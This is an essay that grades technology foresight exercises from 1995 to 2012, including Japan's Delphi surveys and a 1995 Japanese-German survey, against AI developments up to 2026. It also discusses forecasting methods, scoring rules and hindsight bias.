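# Technology foresight reports of 1995 to 2012, graded against what AI did

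## What foresight exercises were, and what AI went on to do

Technology foresight is the organized study of possible or likely futures in science and technology. A single study, called a foresight exercise, is usually meant to guide policy, research funding or company strategy. Between about 1995 and 2012, governments, companies and academics published many of these exercises, with forecasts for 2010, 2015, 2020 or 2025. Some of the forecasts were about machines that would translate speech, drive cars, do housework or hold a conversation. Most of those years have passed, so anyone can now compare the forecasts with what happened.

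Foresight reports took different forms, and a ranked list of "critical technologies" goes wrong in different ways from a story set in 2020. AI also changed so much after 2012 that a fair comparison needs a dated account of what happened, settled before anyone reads the old reports.

### Who paid for foresight, and why

Technology foresight came out of military planning. The US National Research Council, in *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), traced modern technology forecasting to *Toward New Horizons*, a report that a committee under Theodore von Karman wrote for the US Army Air Forces in 1945. The committee surveyed the technology developed during the war and suggested what to research next. A few years later the RAND Corporation began work for the Air Force, and its staff developed the Delphi survey and the scenario, which civilians later adopted. Defense planners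 wanted to know which technologies would matter militarily and to avoid being surprised as often.

Civilian ministries instead used foresight to decide how to divide a research budget. According to Action Foresight's *Science, Technology and Innovation Foresight (STIF)*, government programs began in the 1960s as a way to steer large sums toward the fields with the greatest potential or national importance, often for work that fell between basic science and what industry would develop by itself. Examples include the US Critical Technologies Program, the French Key Technologies Programme and the UK Technology Foresight Programme. Japan has used foresight the longest. According to Cuhls (2016), it had accompanied policymaking there for 50 years.

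A German Delphi survey of 1993 influenced public spending priorities, according to *Living with foresight* in Physics World. A large British program released its results in 1995, and by the start of 1997 public and private bodies had committed over £350 million to initiatives that reflected its priorities. It is hard to say how much of that they would have spent anyway, because an initiative can reflect the program's priorities without resulting from them.

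Companies began forecasting seriously in the 1960s and 1970s, to plan products and guess what competitors would be able to do. Their record with computers was poor. The National Research Council recalled that early forecasters of the personal computer, the cell phone and the internet did not foresee how falling prices would combine with network effects (each new user makes the product more valuable to the others). IBM eventually lost the personal computer market, and AT&T never controlled the cell phone market despite its early dominance.

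Sponsors did not always care most about accuracy. The council considers a forecast successful if decisions based on it turn out better than they would have without it, and the organizers of national programs also valued the new contacts the exercises produced. These are reasonable defenses of an exercise that got dates wrong, but weaker defenses of one that misjudged what was feasible, because a ministry relies on those judgments when it divides money among fields of research.

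### The methods, and what each one yields

The textbook *Forecasting and Management of Technology* sorts hundreds of forecasting techniques into five families: monitoring, expert opinion, trend extrapolation, modeling and scenarios. The exercises of 1995 to 2012 mostly used a handful of methods from these families, often several at once.

A Delphi survey is a questionnaire that organizers put to the same panel of experts two or more times. It lists topics, each a short statement such as "practical use of portable automatic translation systems", and every expert estimates when each topic will come about. The organizers then send back the median answer and the spread, without names, and ask whether anyone wishes to change an answer. They stop after a set number of rounds, or when the answers stop changing. The result is a year for each topic, usually with a range. RAND's staff wanted anonymity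 because open discussion encourages groupthink and lets a forceful person sway the group. According to *Foresight and Roadmapping Methodology*, Japan has run large-scale Delphi surveys since 1969, and the choice of respondents is the key to a good survey.

Some researchers quoted by the National Research Council think the method's push for consensus suppresses valuable information. For example, if six of eleven experts say 2010 and five say never, the median is 2010, and readers won't learn about the five doubters unless the organizers also publish the spread. Answers may also converge in the second round only because people dislike standing apart. And experts can't give a date for a topic that the organizers left off the list.

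An expert panel that ranks technologies starts with a list of candidates and some criteria, such as economic benefit, military need or the strength of the country's own laboratories. The members debate the candidates and score them. The result is a list of "critical" or "key" technologies, typically without a date or a probability for any single advance, so it is hard to prove wrong. *Schwerpunktthema*, an article on foresight in the German journal TATuP, calls such studies the first generation of foresight and argues that they still have a place. It also describes how countries with long experience of foresight have moved from one very broad exercise toward narrower ones.

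A scenario is a story or description of one possible future. Herman Kahn pioneered the technique at RAND while thinking through nuclear deterrence. Writers begin with a question and a few forces whose direction is uncertain, such as economic growth or public trust in technology, and combine them in different ways to produce several contrasting stories. Kahn often started from a "surprise-free" version, though he knew that a future without surprises was unlikely. In a variant called backcasting, planners choose a future first and work back to the present, looking for signposts along the way. Most scenarios come without probabilities, so one that doesn't happen is not strictly a failed forecast, but a critic can still check what all the stories assumed about computers.

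A horizon scan is a broad search for early signs of change. Scanners read journals, news, patents and conference programs, may also interview specialists, and write up what they find as short entries. The closest activity in *Forecasting and Management of Technology* is monitoring, which the textbook does not count as a forecasting method in its own right because it gathers the material that others use to forecast. So the natural test of a scan is whether it mentions an important development at all.

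A roadmap is a sequence of dated technical goals, drawn up by people who expect to do the work. In the best-known example of the period, semiconductor engineers set out the chip features they needed each year and the obstacles to achieving them. Equipment makers then planned for those dates. Such a roadmap partly brings about its own success, so its accuracy is little evidence of how well the same engineers could have foreseen a field they did not control.

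Trend extrapolation uses a series of past measurements to estimate a value for a later year. If a quantity doubles every *T* years, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*T*) in *t* years. The result depends heavily on *T*. Over 20 years, a doubling time of two years gives a factor of about 1,000, while 18 months gives about 10,000. Forecasters often fit an S-curve instead when they study the spread of a new product. In the Fisher-Pry version, the new technology's market share *f* follows *f* = 1/(1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *t*₀))), where *t*₀ is the year it reaches half the market and *k* sets the speed. All these methods assume that whatever drove the past trend will continue to drive it. Forecasting AI from a curve for computing power also requires an assumption about what programs will do with that power.

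### AI as the forecasters knew it

Someone writing a foresight report in 1995 had already seen AI disappoint badly once. In the 1980s AI had meant expert systems, programs in which engineers wrote down a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules. Digital Equipment Corporation used one to configure computer orders, and it grew to thousands of rules. These programs worked within narrow limits but failed on cases nobody had foreseen, and each new rule could interfere with existing ones. By the late 1980s the market for the specialized computers that ran them had collapsed, and many companies avoided the term "AI" for years afterward.

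Statistical methods were doing better. Speech researchers had given up writing rules about sounds and instead estimated probabilities from recordings, and in 1997 Dragon Systems was selling software that took dictation at a normal speaking pace. A group at IBM had applied the same idea to translation. Its program used the bilingual records of the Canadian parliament to learn which English words tend to correspond to which French ones. These systems made plenty of mistakes, but unlike expert systems, they improved when researchers gave them more data. Also in 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, mainly by searching through moves quickly and evaluating positions with a function that people had tuned.

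Neural networks were out of favor around 2000. Interest in them had revived in the late 1980s, and banks used them in the 1990s to read handwritten checks, but networks with many layers were slow and difficult to train on the computers of the day. Many machine learning researchers preferred newer techniques with a clearer mathematical theory, especially support vector machines. A forecaster who consulted leading researchers at the time would have had little reason to expect much from neural networks.

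### Deep learning, language models and scaling

A neural network is a long chain of simple calculations that depend on adjustable numbers called parameters. To train one, a program feeds in an example, measures how far the output is from the right answer, works out how each parameter contributed to the error, and shifts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Deep learning is machine learning with neural networks that have many layers. In a network that recognizes objects in photographs, early layers come to respond to edges and patches of color, later ones to textures and parts, and the last ones to whole objects. Engineers used to design such features by hand, but a deep network learns them from the data, so a similar method can work for speech, text or board games.

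A language model is a system trained to predict text. Given the words so far, it assigns a probability to each possible next piece, and training raises the probability it gives, on average, to what actually comes next (technically, it lowers the mean of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the true continuation). Nobody has to label the data, because the text itself contains the right answers. Predicting the next line of a computer program or the last step of a proof well takes a good deal of what a programmer or mathematician knows. Developers then train the model further on examples and ratings, so that it answers questions and follows instructions. When they also let it run code, search the web or edit files, it becomes an agent that can carry out jobs with many steps.

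Scaling means improving AI by using more computing power, more data and more parameters. The gains are surprisingly regular. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then working with OpenAI, found that a language model's prediction error falls as a power law. When computing power *C* is used efficiently, the error is roughly proportional to *C*^(−0.05), so each tenfold increase in computing power lowers it by about 11 percent. These modest drops in error went together with large gains in what the models could do, although the formula does not predict which abilities will appear when.

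### Ten developments to measure against

The list below gives the ten main events in AI from 2012 to 2026. They cover what forecasters from 1995 to 2012 most often wrote about, or would have needed to write about. Someone interested mainly in biology would also want protein structure prediction on the list.

- Autumn 2012: image recognition. A deep network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won a yearly contest to name the object in a photograph, with 1,000 categories to choose from. Allowed five guesses per picture, it failed on about 15 percent; the next best entry failed on about 26 percent. The network ran on two graphics cards made for video games. Within a few years most research on computer vision had switched to deep learning.

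- March 2016: AlphaGo. DeepMind's program beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of the board game Go, by four games to one. Go has far too many positions for the kind of search that won at chess. AlphaGo combined search with networks that had learned from human games and from play against itself.

- September 2016: neural machine translation. Google began to replace the statistical system behind its translation service with a neural network. In side-by-side ratings by people, the new system made about 60 percent fewer errors on several major language pairs.

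- June 2017: the transformer. Researchers at Google published a network design in which every word of a passage can draw directly on every other. It suits chips that do many calculations in parallel, so it made much larger language models practical.

- January 2020: scaling laws, as above. OpenAI acted on them, and its GPT-3 followed in May with 175 billion parameters. It could attempt a new task from a few examples in the prompt, with no further training.

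- November 2022: ChatGPT. OpenAI put a conversational language model on a public website. For most people this was the first computer program that could discuss nearly any subject in ordinary language.

- September 2024: reasoning models. OpenAI released a model trained, by rewarding correct answers, to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a clear speed-up in several measures of AI progress from about this time, with the caution that it may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to check.

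- 2025 and 2026: coding agents. Models began to take on whole programming jobs, writing code, running it and repairing it. The next paragraphs deal with how far they have come.

- September to November 2026: proofs of famous open problems. OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, on the equations of fluid flow, in September. On November 20 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about prime numbers, found together with the AI model Claude. As Williams recounts in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), it consists of 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs. Alpöge guided the search, and by the account in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the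 Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Claude supplied a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

- September 2026: mass use. OpenAI gave its number of weekly users as 1.2 billion in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), equal to about one person in seven.

The most useful measure of coding agents is the length of the tasks they can finish. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to that duration (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). The model's time horizon is the duration at which the curve crosses 50 percent. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months, according to METR (2026). In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements with much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities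 are improving rapidly*. The doubling time had fallen to about 3.6 months, as Faisal reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), and the best models could finish tasks that take a human expert about a working week.

Doubling every seven months means growing a little over threefold a year, and doubling every 3.6 months means growing tenfold. The contrast is rough, because the tasks changed between the two measurements and the trend depends somewhat on which tasks are chosen. The human times are also uncertain, because in the January 2026 version METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. These problems don't put the direction of the trend in doubt, but they make horizons given in hours less exact than they look.

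### What came slowly, or only in part

Forecasters could also expect too much, and grading them only against AI's successes would hide that error. Driverless cars are a mixed case. In 2004, no vehicle finished a desert race for driverless cars organized by DARPA, the US defense research agency. A year later, five did. In 2020, Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix. By 2026, driverless taxis were common in some cities, but an ordinary buyer still could not get a car that drives itself anywhere in any weather. Whether a forecast of "self-driving cars by 2020" was right therefore depends on whether it meant a working service somewhere or cars that many people owned.

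Household robots are further behind. *居家机器人，何时进家门？* (龚, 2026) reports from a trade fair in Wuzhen in November 2026, where two wheeled robots spread a quilt together, one pausing when the other lost its grip. A robot dog at the fair could not show how it finds lost objects because the crowd got in its way. Engineers there said that working safely and reliably in homes that all differ is harder than any single action. The industry expects robots that patrol a home, fetch things and do simple tidying to reach ordinary households in three to five years. A San Francisco company already offers house cleaning by humanoid robots, according to *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* (Frandino, 2026).

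About 16,500 humanoid robots shipped worldwide in the third quarter of 2026, more than four times as many as a year earlier, according to an estimate in Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *What is a humanoid robot?* (2026). But most humanoids were still research machines, showpieces or part of early factory and warehouse deployments. Any forecast from around 2000 that a robot would do the housework by 2020 was wrong, and even in 2026 almost no household had a robot doing it.

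Progress is uneven even in software. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff asked models to design new tests of AI and judged none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Training by reward works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. Few people in 2000 would have guessed that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would arrive before a robot that can be trusted to tidy an unfamiliar kitchen.

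## How to grade a forecast that is twenty years old

A forecaster can be right about what will happen and wrong about how far it will go. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked AI research and predicted that the optimism of the day would fade, which it did. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh point out in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014) that he had good reasons, such as the trouble that ambiguity in ordinary language would cause computers. But Dreyfus also thought that digital computers might be close to their limits, and they weren't. A single score for a forecast like this would depend mostly on which part the grader cared about.

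### Four marks

So each exercise gets up to four marks, each a hit, a partial or a miss. It gets no mark where it made no claim that can be graded, so a ranked list of technologies without dates gets no mark for timing.

- Capability: did the authors name the main things that AI can now do, such as hold a conversation, write a program or prove a theorem? Naming most of them is a hit and naming some is a partial, provided a reader at the time would have understood the words that way.
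- Timing: how far off were the dates? A typical error of up to five years is a hit, and one of up to ten years is a partial.
- Mechanism: did the authors say how machines would come to do these things? A hit needs both learning from large amounts of data and growing computing power, and either one alone is a partial. Silence is a miss, and so is a forecast that relied on hand-written rules.
- Weight: did the authors rank AI near its real importance? By 2026 it was among the few most important technologies of the period, so a hit means a place near the top of the whole exercise. Prominence among the computing topics alone is a partial.

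The limits for timing are a convention, and five years is generous for a forecast that looked ten years ahead but strict for one that looked thirty. A forecast written around 2000 could not easily earn the mechanism mark, because most leading researchers then had little faith in neural networks. The mechanism still matters because foresight was supposed to guide research budgets. A ministry that correctly expected machine translation by 2015, but thought it would come from hand-written grammars, would have funded the wrong laboratories.

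### Putting numbers on a survey

A survey with separate topics also allows some arithmetic. Let *N* be the number of topics whose forecast year has passed. If *F* of them have come about in full and *P* in part, then

strict realization rate = *F* / *N*

lenient realization rate = (*F* + *P*) / *N*

The timing error of a topic is *a* − *f*, where *a* is the year it came about and *f* is the year the experts gave. A positive error means that it came later than they expected. For omissions, take the ten developments listed in the previous section and let *D* be the number that fell within the period the exercise looked at. If the authors failed to mention *M* of these in any form, then

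omission rate = *M* / *D*

In a hypothetical survey from 2000, experts forecast dates for ten topics, the latest being 2020. A grader at the end of 2026 might fill in the right-hand columns like this.

| Topic | Forecast | What happened by the end of 2026 | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computer beats a top professional at Go | 2020 | Happened in 2016 | Full |
| The public can converse with a computer on everyday subjects | 2015 | Happened in 2022 | Full |
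| Self-driving cars come into general use | 2015 | Driverless taxis run in some cities | Partial |
| Portable translators take over from interpreters | 2010 | Travelers use them; courts still hire interpreters | Partial |
| Robots help with housework in ordinary homes | 2015 | Robot vacuum cleaners are common, but little else | Partial |
| Computers diagnose illness | 2012 | Software reads some scans; doctors usually decide | Partial |
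| Speech replaces typing in offices | 2010 | Dictation works well, but most people still type | Partial |
| Optical processors replace electronic ones | 2018 | No | None |
| Computers replace most classroom teaching | 2015 | No | None |
| Most adults carry an implanted health sensor | 2020 | No | None |

With *F* = 2 and *P* = 5, the strict rate is 2/10, or 20 percent, and the lenient rate is 7/10, or 70 percent. Both are correct, so the agency that ran the survey can report that 70 percent of its topics came about at least in part, while a critic can report that 80 percent did not fully come about.

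The gap between the two rates is always *P*/*N*, so a wide gap suggests that the topics were hard to judge. The gap is narrower for the State of AI Report, an annual review that ends with forecasts for the coming year. Of 69 forecasts made from 2018 to 2025, it counted 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses. It reports a score of 48 percent, or 57 percent with half credit for the partials. Full credit would raise the score to 67 percent.

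Timing errors can mislead even more. In the invented survey, only two topics have fully come about, one four years early and the other seven years late. Their average error is only +1.5 years, but that average leaves out the other eight topics, which have no arrival year. A grader can include them by counting how late each one already is. Self-driving cars, due in 2015, are at least 11 years late, and portable translators that replace interpreters are at least 16. In order, the ten errors are −4, 6, 7, 8, 11, 11, 11, 14, 16 and 16, where every figure except −4 and 7 is a minimum. The median error is therefore at least 11 years.

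Five of the ten developments came by 2020: deep learning's win in image recognition, AlphaGo, neural machine translation, the transformer and scaling laws. The experts had topics on Go and translation but nothing on the other three, so the omission rate is 3/5, or 60 percent. With so few items, one omission more or less changes the rate by 20 points, so the names of the missing items are more informative than the percentage. A very long report can also have a low rate just because it mentions everything once, so the rate needs the weight mark beside it.

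### Where grading goes wrong

Old forecasts are often hard to grade because of their wording. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, reviewed old forecasts to learn how far a grantmaker could rely on new ones, and found many that nobody could grade. A 1977 forecast that the average American car would get 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000 is easy to check. A 1964 forecast was for "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, but it is unclear whether a chess computer would count. Another from 1964 was for a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991, which came true in different decades depending on whether "wide" means thousands of people, millions or billions. In the invented survey, the topic on robots would be graded a miss instead of a partial if it used the words "do the housework" instead of "help".

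Hindsight makes people generous to vague forecasts, because they know which event to look for. *Assessing Kurzweil* sets out rules against this, which volunteers followed when they graded the inventor Ray Kurzweil's 1999 forecasts for 2009. It gives the example "Two mighty towers will fall", which today seems to refer to September 11 but would also fit the decline of two institutions or a film of a Tolkien book. The volunteers therefore had to ask whether someone who believed the forecast in 1999 could have gained by it, and to give ambiguous forecasts no benefit of the doubt. They could also answer "cannot decide", and each worked through the statements in a different random order. The choice of grader matters too. The nine volunteers judged 42 percent of the statements true or weakly true, while a review that Kurzweil commissioned counted 102 of 108 forecasts as correct.

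It helps to have several independent graders, partly because their disagreements show which topics were vague. The best-documented panel graded 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed in 1967 as very likely by 2000. Richard Albright asked eight experts to rate each one separately on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What?", as Muehlhauser (2016) describes in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*. By their average ratings, about 45 percent were accurate. The experts agreed most on plain statements, such as satellite broadcasts direct to homes, and least on loose ones, such as new techniques for keeping fit.

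We can't tell whether a score of 45 percent is good without knowing how hard the topics were. A forecaster can reach 100 percent by sticking to safe statements, such as that computers will get faster. The score therefore has to be compared with what a simple extension of the trend, or a poll of educated people at the time, would have predicted for the same topics. Such a poll almost never exists for old exercises, but a rough substitute is to ask whether a reader at the time would have bet against the topic. The omission rate also gives some protection against safe forecasts, since a survey made up of them will probably have left out the surprises.

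A forecast that is not yet due, such as a topic dated 2035, stays out of *N* even if it has already come about, because otherwise early successes would count while late failures could not. Its timing error still belongs in the record, and for AI some of these errors are large and negative. Graders can also easily declare a forecast a failure too soon. *What we got wrong*, a review by the European Union's security studies institute (EUISS) from before ChatGPT, listed machine translation among the failures of foresight. It argued that machine translation would always need a human translator, but machines now translate most everyday text without one.

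The verdict on the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave AI its name, has also changed over time. Its organizers hoped to make significant progress in a single summer on machines that use language and solve problems reserved for people. In 2014 Armstrong and colleagues called the predictions obviously very wrong and said that none of the tasks had been completed. A grader in 2026 would mark the proposal right about capability but badly wrong about timing. Graders can allow for such changes by saying beforehand what would change a verdict. *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026), which grades eight predictions from an essay that forecast human-level AI by 2027, does this for every verdict and lists two of the predictions separately as too early to grade.

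Knowing the outcome is harder to deal with. The classic experiment is in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper. People read a short account of a little-known event, such as an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the chances of four possible endings. Some of them first learned how the event had supposedly ended, with different groups hearing different endings. People who had heard no ending gave a British victory a 34 percent chance on average, while those who had heard that the British won gave it 57 percent. In all 24 comparisons, people thought an ending likelier if they had heard that it happened, and on average hearing this roughly doubled its odds. When Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they did not know the ending, most could not ignore it.

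Later work supports the effect but suggests it is smaller. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average effect size of 0.39, which psychologists would call small to moderate. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page that tracks attempts to repeat the 1975 experiments, lists two failures and one success, which had 890 participants.

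The experiment also found that the ending people heard changed which facts they thought important, and this result bears more directly on old reports. People who believed the British had won thought it highly relevant that British officers had learned caution from early defeats, while people who believed the British had lost thought it much less relevant. Someone who finds one paragraph on neural networks in a 300-page report from 2000 may make the same mistake and take an aside for a prediction.

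Adding graders does not fix hindsight bias, because all of them have heard of ChatGPT, and averaging does not remove a bias that everyone shares. It helps more to decide what a topic meant from its wording and date before looking at what happened, and to check how much space the report gave it. Armstrong and colleagues also recommend grading without knowing who made the forecast or, if that isn't possible, imagining that it came from someone else, such as Warren Buffett or the Unabomber. No panel set the four marks in the following sections, so each comes with the evidence for it, which readers can use to disagree.

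People remember the reports that came true. Muehlhauser complains that most arguments about long-range forecasting consist of a few prescient examples from one side and a few embarrassing ones from the other. Grading every forecast in an exercise, including the dull ones, avoids this problem, but few sponsors did it. Muehlhauser found no sign that the people behind even the most prominent long-range studies had gone back to check them, though Japan's official forecasters did check theirs.

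### Whether scenarios can be scored

Many scenario writers would object to all of this because they don't offer their scenarios as forecasts. According to AEI (2025), an American think tank, Kahn recalled in 1979 that the group at RAND chose the word "scenario" to make the idea less glamorous, and that nobody was supposed to assume a scenario reflected the real world. True-or-false grading would also penalize planners for covering a range of possible futures, which is the purpose of scenarios. If they write four incompatible stories about 2020, at least three must turn out false, so they can score at most 25 percent, while a team that wrote only one story could score 100 percent.

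I think that settles the matter for single stories, but it does not protect the set.

Planners who publish several scenarios imply that the future will probably fall somewhere among them, and three things about the set can be graded fairly.

For anything measurable, such as the share of people who use a technology, the stories give a range from a lowest to a highest value, and a grader can check whether the true value fell within it. The width of the range also matters, because a range from nobody to everybody is always right but useless.

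The assumptions shared by every story can also be graded, because they work as ordinary predictions. Suppose four stories about 2020 differ over economic growth and public trust, but in all four people still translate every document by hand. The writers have then predicted that machine translation will fail, whether or not they meant to. Armstrong and colleagues go further and treat each scenario as a prediction that certain results will follow if certain conditions hold. Where the conditions did hold, a grader can check the results. Armstrong and colleagues warn against making the extracted claim stronger or weaker than the text supports, which is tempting when the text never states it outright.

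The last is what all the stories left out. No single story has to contain everything, but scenario writers say they are preparing their readers, and they did not prepare them for a development that appears in none of the stories.

Disclaimers deserve some suspicion. Kahn and Wiener wrote that their book was not an attempt to predict any particular aspect of the future, but also that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates behind their 100 innovations. If that was their expected success rate, as Muehlhauser thinks likely, they were far too confident. Some scenario writers now grade their own forecasts. The Institute for the Future's *Foresight Forensics* describes how to check one's old forecasts for what they got wrong, why, and what they missed. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares a detailed scenario with events and puts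 progress on its measurable items at about 65 percent of the predicted pace.

Part of the objection still holds. In *Predicting, deciding, learning*, Hulme and Dessai distinguish scenarios as products from scenarios as a process, and the process can benefit the people who take part however the product turns out. Grading a published text can't measure that benefit.

### Which exercises to grade

Each of the three selection conditions biases the results: the exercises in the next seven sections had to appear between 1995 and 2012, have a text or detailed account available, and contain substantial content on computing.

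The period ends in 2012, the year deep learning won its first famous contest, so nearly all the reports predate the best evidence for it. Extending the period to 2016 would add better forecasts but teach us less about foresight, because that evidence was by then available. Reports from governments and large institutions are easier to find, particularly those published in English. Classified studies and internal company plans are mostly missing, and what companies did publish was often partly advertising. Reports that people still quote because they were right are also easier to find than forgotten ones.

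The condition on computing probably does the most to make the record look better than it was. It excludes any exercise that looked at the future of technology and barely mentioned computers, which is about the worst omission possible. The true omission rate for foresight in this period was therefore probably higher than the included reports suggest. Because the exercises are not a random sample, an average of their marks would not measure how well foresight did in general.

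## Japan's Delphi surveys

Japan has surveyed its experts on the future of technology roughly every five years since 1971. According to *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (Yokoo, 2011), no other country has an unbroken series of this kind. The sixth to ninth surveys came out in 1997, 2001, 2005 and 2010. A smaller survey that Japan ran jointly with Germany in 1995 contains the boldest forecasts about AI.

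### How the surveys worked

The National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP), a government research institute, has run the national surveys since the fifth, in 1992. They follow the usual Delphi procedure, with two rounds of the same questionnaire, but on an unusually large scale. For *The Sixth Technology Forecast Survey* (1997), the organizers wrote to 4,868 people in August 1996 and sent the second questionnaire in December. In the end 3,586 answered, on 1,072 topics ranging from cancer drugs to earthquake prediction.

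No respondent answered every topic. The topics were divided into 14 fields, and only 194 people completed the second round on information technology, which had 79 topics. Respondents rated their own expertise on each topic, and a "low" rating could mean they had only read about it. On each of the first ten information technology topics, between 5 and 45 people rated their expertise as high. The published dates therefore mostly reflect the views of well-informed outsiders. Of all respondents, 98 percent were men and over half were 50 or older.

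Subcommittees of specialists wrote the topics, aiming to keep about a third from the previous survey, revise a third and write the rest from scratch. Most topics specify one of four stages. "Elucidation" means explaining how something works, "development" means a first prototype, "practical use" means a first version that makes economic sense, and "widespread use" means common use. These definitions make the topics much easier to grade than most old forecasts.

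NISTEP calculated the date for each topic as a median, leaving out people who answered "will not be realized" or "do not know". For example, the survey forecast that completely paperless offices would become widespread in 2009, even though 40 percent of respondents thought they never would. Readers have to look up the share of doubters separately.

The 2001 survey was similar in size, with 1,065 topics. NISTEP asked roughly 4,500 people to take part and received about 3,100 final replies, according to its interim report on the eighth survey. By 2010 the survey had shrunk to 832 topics and about 2,900 respondents.

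### The 1995 survey with Germany

In 1993, Germany repeated Japan's fifth survey with its own experts. *Japanese and German Technology Forecast Survey (Mini-Delphi)*, by Satoh, Taguchi and Kuwabara, describes the survey the two countries then wrote together. Committees in both countries proposed topics in eight areas, including solar cells, cancer and artificial intelligence. Respondents suggested a few more, bringing the total to 132, of which 14 were about AI. The survey had 405 Japanese and 459 German respondents.

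The experts expected 12 of the 14 AI topics to come about between 2003 and 2010. The topics included a system that holds a spoken conversation with a vocabulary of tens of thousands of words, one that recognizes photographs as fast as a person does, and a method for turning a specification into a working program. Experts in both countries also rated AI above the other seven areas for its contribution to the economy.

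That rating looks remarkable now partly because of the internet, since "artificial intelligence" in 1995 covered some things that few people would call AI today. Two of the topics with high economic ratings were a system that finds information anywhere in the world within minutes, without the user having to choose a database, and an electronic library that people can consult from home. The experts expected both around 2003. The first is a fair description of web search, which Google was offering by 1998. The other highly rated topics were about using AI to develop software, including the one on turning specifications into programs, and these have held up better as forecasts about AI.

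The joint survey gets a miss for its forecast of how AI would advance. Experts in both countries expected early progress on large distributed AI systems and on faster ways to build general-purpose expert systems. Satoh and colleagues describe these as a likely foundation for other applications. Expert systems ran on hand-written rules, but the machines that came to converse and recognize photographs learned from data.

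Japanese experts tended to give later dates for the most human-like functions, including conversation and photograph recognition, and those dates were closer to the truth. Satoh and colleagues suggest that Japanese researchers knew how difficult pattern recognition was because they had worked a great deal on reading handwritten characters. This is only one comparison, but it fits the idea that people who have struggled with a problem are less likely to expect a quick solution.

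### Fourteen AI topics, graded

The table grades 14 topics as of December 2026. The first three come from the joint survey, and the forecast given for them is the range that covers most of that survey's AI topics. The other 11 come from the 1997 survey. If a topic has not fully come about, the timing error is how late it already is.

| Topic | Forecast | What happened by the end of 2026 | Grade | Timing error in years |
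|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing photographs as fast as a person | 2003–2010 | Happened about 2015 | Full | +5 to +12 |
| Spoken conversation with a large vocabulary | 2003–2010 | Happened in 2023 | Full | +13 to +20 |
| Practical programs from specifications | 2003–2010 | Happened in 2025 | Full | +15 to +22 |
| Face and voice recognition for security | 2005 | Happened about 2005 | Full | 0 |
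| Automatic summaries of books and documents | 2009 | Happened in 2021 | Full | +12 |
| Widespread 3D recognition of moving objects | 2010 | Happened about 2010 | Full | 0 |
| Widespread voice typing in Japanese, for any speaker | 2011 | Happened about 2012 | Full | +1 |
| Phone calls translated between Japanese and English as well as by an interpreter | 2012 | Phones translate simple calls | Partial | At least +14 |
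| Quick development of large software without errors | 2012 | Quick, but not without errors | Partial | At least +14 |
| Robots that judge their surroundings and decide for themselves | 2014 | Happened in 2020, with driverless taxis | Full | +6 |
| Robots that find and rescue disaster victims | 2015 | Robots help to search; people do the rescuing | Partial | At least +11 |
| Widespread self-driving cars | 2011–2016 | Driverless taxis run in some cities | Partial | At least +10 |
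| An explanation of human creativity that computer science can use | 2023 | No | None | At least +3 |
| A chip that understands and shares human emotions | 2024 | Programs recognize emotions; sharing them is doubtful | Partial | At least +2 |

Eight of the 14 topics have fully come about and five have partly come about, which gives a strict rate of 57 percent and a lenient rate of 93 percent. These rates are weak evidence about the surveys as a whole, because the table only covers topics close to what AI later did. The timing errors are more informative. If each predicted range is counted as its last year, which favors the experts, the median error is at least 8 years. The surveys therefore get a partial for timing, which could become a miss because the errors on the last two topics grow every year.

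Some of the grades depend on how strictly one reads the topic. The 1997 topic on summaries described a prototype that lets the user adjust the length. Microsoft's Word 97 already did this by picking out sentences, so a lenient grader could say that the experts were forecasting something that already existed. The table instead uses 2021, when OpenAI had a language model that could summarize whole novels in its own words. The conversation topic could likewise be dated to 2011, when Apple put Siri on its phones, but Siri mostly handled single requests. Someone who pictured a walking machine in 1997 may not accept a driverless taxi as an intelligent robot, though it has cameras and microphones and makes its own decisions.

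Tasks that involve recognizing a signal, such as a face, a moving body or spoken words, arrived close to the forecast year, but tasks that require understanding a text came 12 or more years late. The experts expected the first machine that summarizes books to arrive two years before voice typing became common, but it came about nine years after. They seem to have underestimated how much harder it is for a machine to understand text than to recognize speech.

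Most of the uses in the table came later than forecast, but in at least one case the computing power came earlier. The 1997 forecast for a computer that performs more than 10 trillion calculations per second was 2008. Japan's Earth Simulator, a supercomputer for climate research, ran at over three times that speed in 2002.

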